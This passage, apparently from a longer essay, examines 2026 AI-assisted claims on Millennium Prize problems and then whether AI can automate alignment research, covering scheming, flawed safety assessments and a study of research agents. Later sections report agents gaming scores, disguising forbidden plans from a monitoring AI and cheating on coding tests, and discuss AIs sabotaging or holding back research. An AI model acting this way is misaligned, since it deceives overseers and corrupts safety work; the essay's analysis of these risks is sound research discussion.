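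Timing people after the solution is public doesn't show how long they would have needed without it either, since they already know where to look. Experts can guess, but their guesses depend on what they imagine knowing at the start. If Wood is right, a team told to look for a counterexample would have needed only about as long as the nine mathematicians spent studying the model's proof, whereas the whole field had not found one in eighty years without that hint.

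## What the 2026 claims on the Millennium Prize problems required

The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven problems for its million-dollar prizes in 2000, and by the summer of 2026 mathematicians had solved only one of them, the Poincaré conjecture. If any famous problems need more than human ability to solve, some of these should. Between September and November 2026, AI systems and people working with them produced claims on three of the other six. Mathematicians had not forgotten these problems, so they are a harder test of premises 2 and 3 than the Erdős lists.

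### Navier–Stokes with an outside force

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. For a fluid whose volume can't change, the main equation is:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f is an outside force, such as stirring. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that solutions exist in a generalised sense. For the next ninety years nobody could show whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth or can *blow up*, meaning its speed becomes infinite within a finite time.

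Charles Fefferman of Princeton University wrote the official description of the problem, which offers four routes to the prize, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. Routes A and B are proofs that smooth flows last forever without an outside force. Routes C and D are proofs that a flow can break down, and these may use a smooth outside force.

The force makes a breakdown easier to construct, because a mathematician can work backwards. She can invent a flow that blows up, put it into the equation and let f be whatever is left over. Usually f becomes infinite too, which the rules forbid, so she must design the flow to make the huge terms cancel and leave a smooth f. Even then she has not shown that A is false, because the fluid might not blow up without the force. Most experts leave the force out of the equation, and some may regard a forced solution as a loophole,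 according to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*.

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had worked for years on the version of the problem with a force. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces their method to Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 doctoral dissertation. By 2023 they had constructed a blowup, with a rough force, for a version of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction (ν = 0). They build the flow in layers. Tao (2026) explains that each step adds small, rapidly varying waves, which the existing flow amplifies exponentially until they dominate it, in time for the next layer. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the total force for infinitely many layers was rough, and the remaining step was to make it smooth.

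Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who later released the Riemann proof, took that step for the Euler equations on August 15th, 2026. They had worked on the approach with several AI models for about a year, and progress was slow for most of that time.

OpenAI launched its run on all the open Millennium problems on September 1st, after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two of them. OpenAI describes the work roughly as follows:

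1. Staff gave the agents, which ran on a new internal model, some easier problems as well. On Navier–Stokes, some groups received A and B and others C and D.
2. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on one of the easier problems and showed that the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force.
3. Staff then moved agents off the other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler solution and set them to work on Navier–Stokes. When a further trained version of the model became available, they switched to it.
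4. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and share them with the others.
5. On September 5th, about 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof of C and D. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours turning it into Lean.

The launch doesn't give a success rate of one in six, because the attempts on the other five problems stopped early rather than failed. After a few days, the agents on those problems lost the other agents they were working with. Four days after the Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI's models also had a written proof for part of the Yang–Mills problem.

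The agents that worked on Navier–Stokes wrote about 130 billion tokens, or 13 million each if there were 10,000 agents throughout. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the computing cost several million dollars. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, which makes the Navier–Stokes share about $6.5 million. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes a higher estimate from Mowshowitz, that a customer would have paid around $22 million.

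Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours would put in 880,000 hours, or 440 working years of 2,000 hours each. That is an upper limit, since many agents joined late. The total is close to the 500 researcher-years in the earlier worked example, although an agent that writes 40 tokens a second may do much more in an hour than a person. So effort could explain a good deal of this success.

The amount of work explains less of the Euler result. A hundred agents working for 50 hours put in 5,000 hours, which is two and a half years of one person's work. Even if each agent-hour was worth ten human hours, the total would be 25 years of one person's work, and many specialists had studied the question for decades.

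#### Whose programme was it?

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had learned of a promising direction from his work with Alpöge, and whether drafts the pair kept in Codex had contributed. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen any of the pair's work before its release. At first the company could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had improved its models. It later said that an internal investigation had ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts. OpenAI acknowledges that the pair reached the forced Euler result first.

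Buckmaster thinks the agents were completing Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's programme. Alpöge has said that the proof looks more like a different Euler proof that he and Buckmaster had, according to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on the older programme. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet. The case for unusual ability is much stronger if the agents found a separate route in four days than if they followed the programme and supplied one missing step.

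Besides posing the question, people chose the easier problems, recognised from the Euler result where to concentrate, and passed ideas between groups. OpenAI acknowledges in its paper that mathematicians and AI models produced the result together, according to the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026).

#### The paper and the code

On September 11th the Clay Institute said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that OpenAI's Lean code and its written paper contain different arguments. In one lemma, the paper controls a function's first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function, but the code needs m + 5, a weaker estimate reached by a different calculation. Elsewhere the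 code proves a different bound on the effect of pressure.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the theorem is true, because the code establishes it, but they take no position on whether the written proof is correct. They also show how easily the code and the written proof can differ. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked the model to turn this proof into Lean, it returned a correct proof with the right factors. Someone who saw only that the code compiled might have believed that the original proof was correct.

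OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* in Hindustan Times. That would not cast doubt on the theorem, but a mathematician who reads the paper to judge how much ability the proof took may be judging an argument that nobody has checked.

### Navier–Stokes without a force

In a 79-page paper posted on November 20th, written after further work with AI, Buckmaster and Alpöge claim that a fluid can blow up with no outside force. If they are right, A is false and the loophole no longer matters. But the proof depends on a file of numerical data that they had not released by November 25th, according to Hindustan Times, so outsiders could not fully check the proof.

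Even if this result holds up, it would be weaker evidence of what an AI can do alone than OpenAI's is, because Buckmaster is a specialist in fluid equations and the pair had spent more than a year on closely related problems. It would also cast doubt on the claim that only a swarm of 10,000 agents could get this far, since two people with AI models would have solved the harder version ten weeks later, although by then they could study OpenAI's proof.

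### Half of Yang–Mills

The Yang–Mills prize requires proving that the theory exists, by constructing it without approximations, and that it has a *mass gap*, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI claims to have proved only that the theory exists.

OpenAI's models finished a written proof on September 9th and a Lean version on October 16th, according to the company's announcement, quoted in the blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop*. OpenAI announced the result on October 26th but kept the 1,147-page written proof private while a committee of five physicists examined it. On November 10th the committee said it was satisfied that the roughly one million lines of Lean matched the problem. Mint reports that the committee did "not claim to fully understand" the written proof. The written proof was released later in November, after complaints about the secrecy.

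The human starting point is clearer here, since the proof builds on Balaban's techniques. If Witten is right that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have solved the problem by the 1990s, the field mainly lacked people both able and willing to do such long and complicated work.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI has earned even half of the prize. Mathematicians usually construct such a theory in a finite box and then let the box grow without limit. A *compactness* argument shows that some sequence of growing boxes converges to a limit, but not that every sequence reaches the same limit, or what that limit is like. Witten and Arthur Jaffe's official description excludes existence proofs of this weak kind unless other techniques establish the limit's properties. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, from the same blog, argues that OpenAI's proof is of this kind. According to HeadTopics' *Leading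 Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, OpenAI notes in its paper that it does not prove the limit is unique.

Jaffe and Witten, who wrote the rule, take the result seriously, but that doesn't mean it satisfies the rule. Jaffe sits on the committee that accepted the proof, and Witten calls it a "very important milestone". Their description had said that known methods could probably be extended to cover the finite box, but that nobody had a method for making the box infinite. If the model completed the finite box and then used compactness, it did the part that experts thought feasible and avoided much of the step for which no method was known.

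Witten believes that the mass gap offers no such starting point, and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". The problem is therefore a useful test of the explanation that AI systems succeed by completing human work. That explanation will be much harder to defend if a system proves the mass gap in the next year or two, and more plausible if systems keep solving problems that come with a plan but keep failing on this one.

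### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis was 167 years old when Alpöge released his Lean proof, though many experts had spent little time working on it directly. A month earlier, Terence Tao had suggested that humans and AI together might prove it by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes. In that setting, whole numbers are replaced by objects such as polynomials, which can be added, multiplied and factorised in much the same way but also allow calculus. We can differentiate x² + 1 but not the number 7, so Stepanov's method does not carry over directly.

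Alpöge says he found a substitute for the calculus, a chain of transformations called theta lifts. He had chosen the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude supplied other key steps, including how long the chain had to be. It proposed the square root of X, a quantity in the argument, according to IBTimes' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026). Alpöge writes that near the end Claude "far outpaced me". He admits that his mastery of some of the mathematics is limited, especially higher-rank automorphic forms, and says his own summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense".

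If this account is accurate, Claude was more capable than Alpöge in the later part of the work. Alpöge is an excellent mathematician, but premise 3 compares the system with the best human in the domain. Other people know far more than he does about automorphic forms, and nobody has shown that Claude surpassed them. Alpöge had also wanted to prove the hypothesis since he was a student, and he saw how Stepanov's method might be rescued. A less able partner might have sent Claude in a useless direction.

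The work took about six weeks, according to Business Today's *167 year old maths puzzle*. That is very little effort for Alpöge, but Claude wrote 17 million lines of Lean. A person writing 200 working lines a day would need 340 working years to produce that many. Much of the code may be padding, since Alpöge has said that it "is full of garbage".

#### Who has checked it

The certificate that the Lean and Mathlib communities issued on November 21st covered both the statement of the Riemann Hypothesis and its proof, although Hindustan Times wrote on November 25th that nobody outside the team had yet confirmed that the Lean code correctly stated the problem. Andrew Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, independently compiled all 175,187 files without errors and found that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. Two separately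 written checkers also accepted the whole proof. James Maynard of the University of Oxford said he was 98 or 99% certain that it was correct.

The Clay Institute has been slower. Its website still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on November 22nd, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). In early December, IBTimes' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the institute had not decided whether to give Alpöge the prize. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, had told the BBC that "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era". Those rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to have gained general acceptance among mathematicians, so a decision before the end of 2028 is unlikely.

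#### A rival proof written without AI

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University announced that Alessandro Maria Masullo had a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* says that Masullo had shared it months earlier with other mathematicians, who are still working through it.

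This draft could be a rare test of whether people would have solved a problem without a machine, because Masullo was working before he could have seen a machine's solution. If his proof is correct, the Riemann hypothesis was within human reach in 2026, and premise 2 is false for the most famous open problem in mathematics. If the proof fails, we learn little, because mathematicians have produced many failed proofs of the hypothesis.

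### Two claims from outside the prize list

Along with Yang–Mills, OpenAI announced two other results on October 26th. One is a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space is needed to turn an infinitely thin needle in every direction. Mathematicians had settled it in up to three dimensions, and OpenAI says its proof covers any number of dimensions. Hong Wang won a Fields Medal in 2026 partly for her work on the three-dimensional case, according to the Clay Mathematics Institute's *2026 fields medals*. If OpenAI's proof is right, the model extended a very recent human breakthrough.

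The other is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how quickly any algorithm can solve a certain kind of problem. Computer scientists had long believed it and built other results on it. As with the unit distance conjecture, that belief may be the main reason nobody had disproved it.

OpenAI published the AI's output for both results. Hindustan Times reported that by early November experts were only beginning to work out what the results meant, so neither should be treated as strong evidence yet.

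### A checked proof and an understood one

Premises 2 and 3 are about how hard a theorem was to prove, which can't be judged from a Lean check. Somebody has to understand the proof. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, wrote after the Riemann announcement that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things".

Humans do not yet understand most of these results. The Yang–Mills committee certified a proof that it did not claim to understand. Daniel Litt said that no human yet understood the Riemann proof, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published a draft explanation of its methods, and Alpöge has promised a proper written version. Press reports described a machine-written draft of more than 250,000 pages, but Alpöge later apologised for a joke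 about that figure, so the figure is best ignored.

The proof may turn out to be much simpler than it looks. Alpöge expects most of it to become unnecessary once somebody finds a better approach, and he argues that the hypothesis "should be easy". Timothy Gowers's idea of counting the hints an expert would need could help assess what Claude achieved. If a specialist could reconstruct the proof after hearing "adapt Stepanov's method with a long chain of theta lifts", mathematicians lacked one good idea, and a person supplied part of it. If the specialist would need dozens of further hints, each surprising, Claude did something much more impressive. Nobody will know which is closer to the truth until more people have read the proof.

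### Completing human work or going beyond it

Vishnu Jejjala, a theoretical physicist at Wits University, thinks the Yang–Mills result shows AI carrying out long and difficult arguments when the target is fixed. For Yang–Mills, the theory was known, a strategy existed and a computer could check the answer. Much the same is true of forced Navier–Stokes if the agents followed Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. On this reading, as with Fermat's Last Theorem, the number of years each problem was open greatly overstates how much people had tried and failed with the relevant approach. Very few people had pursued forced blowups, and only since about 2021.

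But the last step of a programme can still be hard. Martínez-Zoroa presumably knew his method better than anyone, and he had not managed to make the force smooth. Number theorists had known of Stepanov's proof for 57 years and had good reason to want a version for whole numbers. The gap between Stepanov's proof and the Riemann hypothesis was so wide that it is misleading to say the new proof completed a human programme. If all the difficulty lay in the last step, the fact that people had taken the earlier ones is only weak evidence that they could have taken the last.

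Some evidence also suggests that more capable models helped. OpenAI started its run partly because it had seen a "step change" in its new model's performance. Buckmaster and Alpöge made slow progress for most of a year before their breakthrough in August. The available models improved over that time, but the pair's own understanding must have improved too.

OpenAI's run can't show whether the new model or the huge number of agents explains the result, because the company used both at the same time and then upgraded the model partway through. A better test would give an older model the same 130 billion tokens and no access to anything published since August 2026.

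Yudkowsky takes the Riemann proof as a serious warning. Understanding AI quotes him as writing that people had named the hypothesis in advance as "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Choosing a test beforehand is good practice because it prevents anyone from picking one to fit the result. But in the best-known version of this idea, from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, an AI set to prove the hypothesis turns the solar system into computing equipment. Claude produced the proof with Alpöge's help in about six weeks. Either the problem was easier than people had assumed, or a system can have the necessary mathematical ability without the rest of what Bostrom imagined.

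All the results that hold up go beyond what the field had previously achieved. The Riemann proof and the unforced Euler result are the best evidence that an AI system has exceeded the best individual human in some part of mathematics, though neither proves it. None of the claims shows that a problem was beyond human ability, and Masullo's draft may show that humans could have proved the Riemann hypothesis. The table shows the status of the claims in early December 2026.

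| Claim | Open since | Human starting point | People's part in 2026 | Reported effort | Checks | Reading supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced Navier–Stokes (OpenAI) | 1934 | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, though disputed | Moved agents and shared their ideas | About 10,000 agents, up to 88 hours | Lean proof accepted; paper differs from code | Above the field's record |
| Unforced Navier–Stokes (Buckmaster and Alpöge) | 1934 | Earlier work on fluid equations | Two mathematicians worked with AI | More than a year on related problems | Numerical file missing on November 25th | None until checked |
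| Yang–Mills existence (OpenAI) | 1980s or earlier | Balaban | Little public detail | 1,147 pages, about 1m lines of Lean | Committee satisfied; critics say it falls short of the prize rules | Above the field's record |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge with Claude) | 1859 | Stepanov | Alpöge chose the approach | About six weeks, 17m lines of Lean | Statement and proof certified; Clay undecided | Above the field's record, possibly above the best individual |

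## Whether aligning AI needs a system abler than its researchers

The Riemann hypothesis has been open since 1859, while researchers have worked on aligning superhuman AI for about two decades, and for most of that time there were very few of them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), calls alignment a young field, without many experts or many examples of good work. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), write that they have far more exciting research directions than people to pursue them. Alignment is therefore short of effort, because many promising ideas remain untried, though it may also lack other things.

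Suppose, generously, that 1,000 people have worked on alignment full time for five years. Under the assumptions of the earlier worked example, 5,000 researcher-years of failure would raise from 20% to 36% the chance that no amount of human-level effort will suffice. Many of those people were working on the behavior of current chatbots, which may have little to do with superintelligence. If only a tenth of their work counts, the chance rises only to 30%. As with the conjectures, the record of failure alone can't justify near-certainty that human-level effort will never be enough.

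Alignment researchers have also been unable to experiment on a system much more capable than people, because nobody has ever had one. Mathematicians who failed to prove a conjecture could at least study the conjecture itself. Alignment researchers have had to study weaker systems as stand-ins, and AI systems doing this research would have to start with the same ones.

### The one-year research agent

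Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a merely human-level AI could not solve alignment. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, an essay from 2025, replies that developers don't need an AI that exceeds humanity's geniuses. They need agents that they can trust with machine-learning research projects of about a year. The plan runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers train agents on research tasks that would take a human expert twelve months, while people can still check that the agents follow instructions.
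2. They ask those agents to build a system that people can trust with 24-month tasks.
3. They ask that system to build one that people can also trust with other kinds of work, such as leadership and diplomacy.
4. Each new system builds the next, until the latest is far abler than people and still follows instructions.

No system in this chain has to align anything much more capable than itself. But step 2 works only if building a trustworthy 24-month agent is a 12-month task, and it isn't obvious how an agent could supervise work it couldn't do.

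The essay suggests two ways for 12-month agents to grade a 24-month agent. Many of them could work together on the grading. Or they could ask it questions whose answers they already have but withhold from it, such as forecasts of events that have since happened. Having the answers would let them grade it on questions they couldn't answer themselves.

The plan also relies on the amount of research that AI could do. The essay imagines 10,000 copies working at ten times human speed, which would put in 100,000 researcher-years every year and match the field's 5,000 in under three weeks. In the earlier model, a year of this work would have about a 28% chance of solving alignment, and ten years about 49%. Those odds are good for a problem that everyone has supposedly failed to solve, but they are terrible if human survival depends on the plan.

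Even these odds are probably too high, because they count each copy as a separate researcher who never repeats another's work. Copies also can't divide up work in which each step builds on the last, so a discovery that needs thirty years of such work would still take three years. The essay concedes that this might matter and suggests that the AIs could help arrange a short pause in AI development. A commenter points out that the agents' experiments would also need computing power, which extra researchers don't supply.

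The essay's author accepts that thousands of one-year agents would together be smarter than the smartest geniuses. On one reading, that would meet the requirement for ability on page 190. The author doubts that a thousand copies of a trustworthy researcher would suddenly want to take over. But a group can behave worse than its members. A study on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents did. So developers would have to test the whole team as well as its individual agents.

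Much of this reasoning is older than the essay, which credits Carlsmith and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. Christiano argues that AI can help with alignment well before it is superhuman. In 2018 he and two colleagues proposed iterated amplification. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives each to a copy of the current AI and combines the answers. Developers train the next AI to give the combined answer by itself, and the person then uses copies of that AI to tackle harder questions. Each new AI only has to match what a person could do with copies of the previous one.

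Matthew Barnett, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that judging work is usually easier than producing it. If so, people could tell when an AI slightly smarter than themselves was behaving badly, correct it in training, and then use it to help align the next one. Both arguments require that people can split up the problem and judge the pieces, so they fail if everything depends on one piece that nobody can judge.

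### How the chain might break

Commenters on the essay repeatedly raise Vaniver's objection that the plan already assumes a solution to alignment. One commenter notes that Claude still cheats on programming tasks that take an hour. Programmers can catch some of this cheating automatically, for example by checking whether the model has altered the tests. They have no automatic check for whether a change to an AI makes it more likely to follow instructions or better at evading oversight.

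The author replies that the one-year agent would face nothing very new, because developers would train it to follow instructions on one-year research tasks and then give it similar ones. The author considers this a much smaller leap than putting an AI in charge of an army and telling it to do what it thinks best.

This answers part of the objection, because developers would only need to get reliable behaviour on familiar work, not know how to align a superintelligence. But a second commenter argues that a year of valuable research requires general problem-solving, and that an agent capable of it could also ask why it was doing the work. An agent that concluded it had other goals might behave well until the stakes were high enough. Researchers call this covert pursuit of other goals *scheming*. The essay's author admits that early human-level agents might scheme, but considers it uncertain.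 So the plan at least requires developers to be able to prevent or detect scheming, which is one of the hardest parts of alignment.

Another objection is that the risk of losing alignment accumulates over many steps. If alignment has a 98% chance of surviving each step, a figure one commenter proposed for illustration, its chance of surviving ten steps is about 82% (0.98¹⁰), and its chance of surviving fifty is about 36% (0.98⁵⁰).

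Ten steps might be plenty, since ten doublings would take an agent from one-year tasks to thousand-year ones. But the essay's optimistic conclusion depends on keeping each step small. Halving the size of the steps doubles their number, so the overall chance of success improves only if the risk per step falls by more than half.

This calculation assumes that failures are permanent. If people or AIs caught and repaired half of the failures before the next step, the chance of surviving fifty steps would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. The essay also suggests that partly aligned systems will tend to build better aligned ones. One commenter compares these partly aligned systems to parents who hope their children will be more moral than they are. That could happen, but a system can only correct a fault that it recognises as one.

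The third objection is that each level of ability may bring a new kind of problem. A commenter gives the example of hallucination, where a model makes up an answer. A model that no longer hallucinates is a better overseer, but that hardly helps it with the next problem, such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The commenter also doubts that an AI that follows accounting rules has learned much that would help it stop another AI, one running a vast engineering project, from seizing power.

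The author answers that the overseers improve along with the systems they oversee, so the gap between them never becomes large. The same commenter compares this to computer security, where engineers patch old holes while new features open others, and decades of patching have not brought the number of holes close to zero. I don't think anyone can settle this by argument, because it depends on how much the problems at one level have in common with those at the next, and researchers have only seen the lowest levels.

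### Carlsmith's plan

Carlsmith aims for AI slightly more capable than the one-year agent. It would be able to safely do every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He calls this an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term he borrows from Jan Leike.

Carlsmith used to ask how hard it would be for people alone to align a superintelligence, but he now thinks that was the wrong question. Building a safe AI researcher should be no harder than building a safe superintelligence, and people who couldn't align a superintelligence directly might still be able to build AI researchers that could help them do it. If he is right, even a long record of human failure to align a superintelligence would be weak evidence against his plan, because few people have yet tried and failed to build a safe AI researcher.

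He would choose the first tasks by how easily people can check the results. Checking is easiest when the aim is to raise one number, as in much of the research that makes AI more capable. It takes more judgement in what he calls normal science, but people have a good record of telling whether an experiment was sound or mathematics was correct. It is hardest in conceptual research, such as philosophy or predictions about the distant future, where people can do little except think about the answer.

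A lot of alignment research is normal science, and Carlsmith would automate that first. AI systems could run huge numbers of experiments on how to look inside models, how to detect scheming, and how training on one task affects behaviour on another. They could also improve people's methods for using AI to check AI. He hopes people could then use those methods to judge conceptual work, which they can't yet judge reliably.

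He is not sure they could. He finds it hard to imagine ordinary people hired online for small jobs correctly judging new research in string theory, even with AI help. Alignment researchers might one day be in the same position.

Under Carlsmith's plan, people would keep checking the work for as long as they could add anything. He distinguishes this from a *hand-off*, where humans no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research safe or good. He says people could in principle still supervise AI researchers significantly better than themselves.

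Carlsmith accepts that Yudkowsky and Soares could be right about the ability required. Top-human-level research might not be enough, however much of it is done, even if it first produced somewhat abler researchers. In that case, he thinks people should either never build superintelligence or find ways to enhance human researchers, for example by running detailed copies of human brains on computers. He doesn't claim to know that premise 2 is false for alignment, but he thinks it is worth finding out. He also thinks automated research could provide evidence of danger even if it never produced a solution.

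He also expects that any AI capable of escaping human control could do alignment research as well as the best human researchers. If so, somebody would probably have such an AI before humans lost control. But they might not get honest work from it, because a scheming AI could hold back its best research or sabotage what it handed over.

### Errors that nobody catches

The arguments so far have mostly concerned an AI that is too weak or too dishonest. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that even if the AI systems doing the research are capable and honest, they could lead a company to release a dangerous system by mistake.

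A company needs an estimate of the probability that its next system is scheming. Bowkis and colleagues call this an overall safety assessment. Nobody can measure this probability directly, because that would mean giving the system a chance to do serious harm and watching what it did. Researchers instead use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, signals from inside the model, or experiments on weaker models that they have trained to misbehave. Someone then has to judge how much those results reveal about the real system.

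There are no clear criteria for that judgement, and people may be consistently bad at it. If developers train AI systems to produce research that human reviewers approve of, the errors that survive will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals to the model under examination that it is being tested.

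Mathematics has a defence against this, because the proof checker Lean rejects an invalid proof however persuasive it looks. Most sciences correct such errors more slowly. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. That error lasted for decades but caused no deaths. If a safety assessment of a superintelligence were wrong, the first sign might be the catastrophe it was supposed to rule out.

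The assessment can also be wrong even when every individual result is right. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new model is scheming, and researchers give it ten tests. An honest model always passes, while a scheming one passes each test half the time. If the tests are independent and the model passes all ten, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%.

Now suppose that all ten tests depend on the same assumption about how models work. There is a 20% chance that the assumption is wrong, and if it is, a scheming model will pass every test. After ten passes, the chance that the model is scheming is about 17%, roughly 170 times what the researchers believe. They can make this error even if none of the ten papers contains a mistake, because they treat the results as independent evidence.

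More research of the same kind would barely help. After a thousand such tests the figure would still be about 17%, because almost all the remaining doubt is about the assumption. This is a serious problem for the 10,000 copies, because they would share the same blind spots and could produce far more papers than anyone could examine for shared weaknesses. A search for a proof needs only one copy to be right, but all 10,000 could agree on a safety assessment that is wrong.

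Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies. The first is to train AI on research tasks that people can judge and hope that the skill carries over to those they can't. To know whether it had, developers would need to understand how such skills carry over or find a way to judge the harder tasks. The second is *scalable oversight*, the use of AI to help people supervise work that they couldn't judge unaided. One example is iterated amplification. Another is debate, in which two AI systems argue until the dispute comes down to a point that a person can decide. Both methods break a hard question into smaller ones, but some of these will still call for difficult judgements, and existing methods have no good way to combine the answers when their errors are linked.

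This is also a problem for Carlsmith's plan, since the experimental work he would start with involves many judgements of the same kind. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up the situation and what the model's response means. Even choices that look minor may affect the final assessment. Carlsmith could reply that the first AI researchers should study this very problem, and Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments on it. In one, non-experts would supervise AI on questions that experts can already answer, which would show how often the supervisors were fooled.

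None of this depends on the AI being more capable than people. Human researchers make linked errors too, and a team of ordinary human ability could fool itself as badly as a superhuman one. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's second objection, whether or not their first holds.

### Ten failures and 28 researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported what AI systems could already do as researchers when success was easy to measure. Another version of the paper has a more modest title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

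The targets were ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy, privacy violations and giving in to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small open model:

1. The agents read a survey of earlier research and one another's results.
2. Each agent proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any result.
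3. A monitoring AI read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip.
5. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agent tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The score measured how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result a method closed. A method that raised a model's result on a test from 40% to 70% would close half the gap. The agents had to improve on three to five tests at once, and failing to improve on any one of them reduced the total score to zero. Chen and colleagues also threw out methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

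The agents made progress on all ten. Their leading methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further trials worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In most cases the improvement also appeared in Petri, a tool that tests whether a model misbehaves in long simulated conversations.

For comparison, 28 researchers averaging 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human one on each of the seven, but the agents and the researchers worked under very different conditions.

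| | Agents | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Failures covered | 10 | 7 |
| Workers | 5 for each failure | 28 in total |
| Time allowed | Up to 48 hours | Up to 8 hours each |
| Methods scored | About 150 for each failure | 30 in total |
| Could revise after seeing a score | Yes | No |
| Cost per hour | About $4 for each agent | $150 for each person |

Anthropic says it doesn't regard this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not revise their methods. It prefers to see the result as support for a division of labour in which Claude finds promising methods and people refine them. Chen and colleagues add that picking the best of about 150 noisy scores makes the agents look better than they are, and that researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and resources, might have had stronger ideas.

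The agents overtook the best human method after 6.4 hours on average, which is 32 hours of work across five agents. The humans had at most 224 hours between them, or 32 for each of the seven failures. So the agents didn't need much more working time to get ahead, but they could see what had failed and try something else. On three of the failures, no human method both passed the checks on general ability and improved the model's score, so the agents had very little to beat. To find out whether the agents were more capable or just had better feedback, Chen and colleagues would have to give the humans the same scoring program and let them keep trying.

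On deception, Anthropic reports that Claude closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. But the human figure is the average of six people's proposals, and Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

The agents' proposals don't suggest exceptional ability either. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a published technique that the agents improved by repeated trials. This is patient work on ideas that people already had, much like the AI successes on neglected Erdős problems. The agents also didn't seem to need human guidance, since thirty runs that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction.

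The agents also occasionally tried to cheat, and monitoring found attempts in 39 of 1,601 cases. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. Others tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI that reviewed it. None of the reported methods came from a cheating attempt, but Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating because the model still tends to reveal its intentions in its written reasoning, but warns that future models might not.

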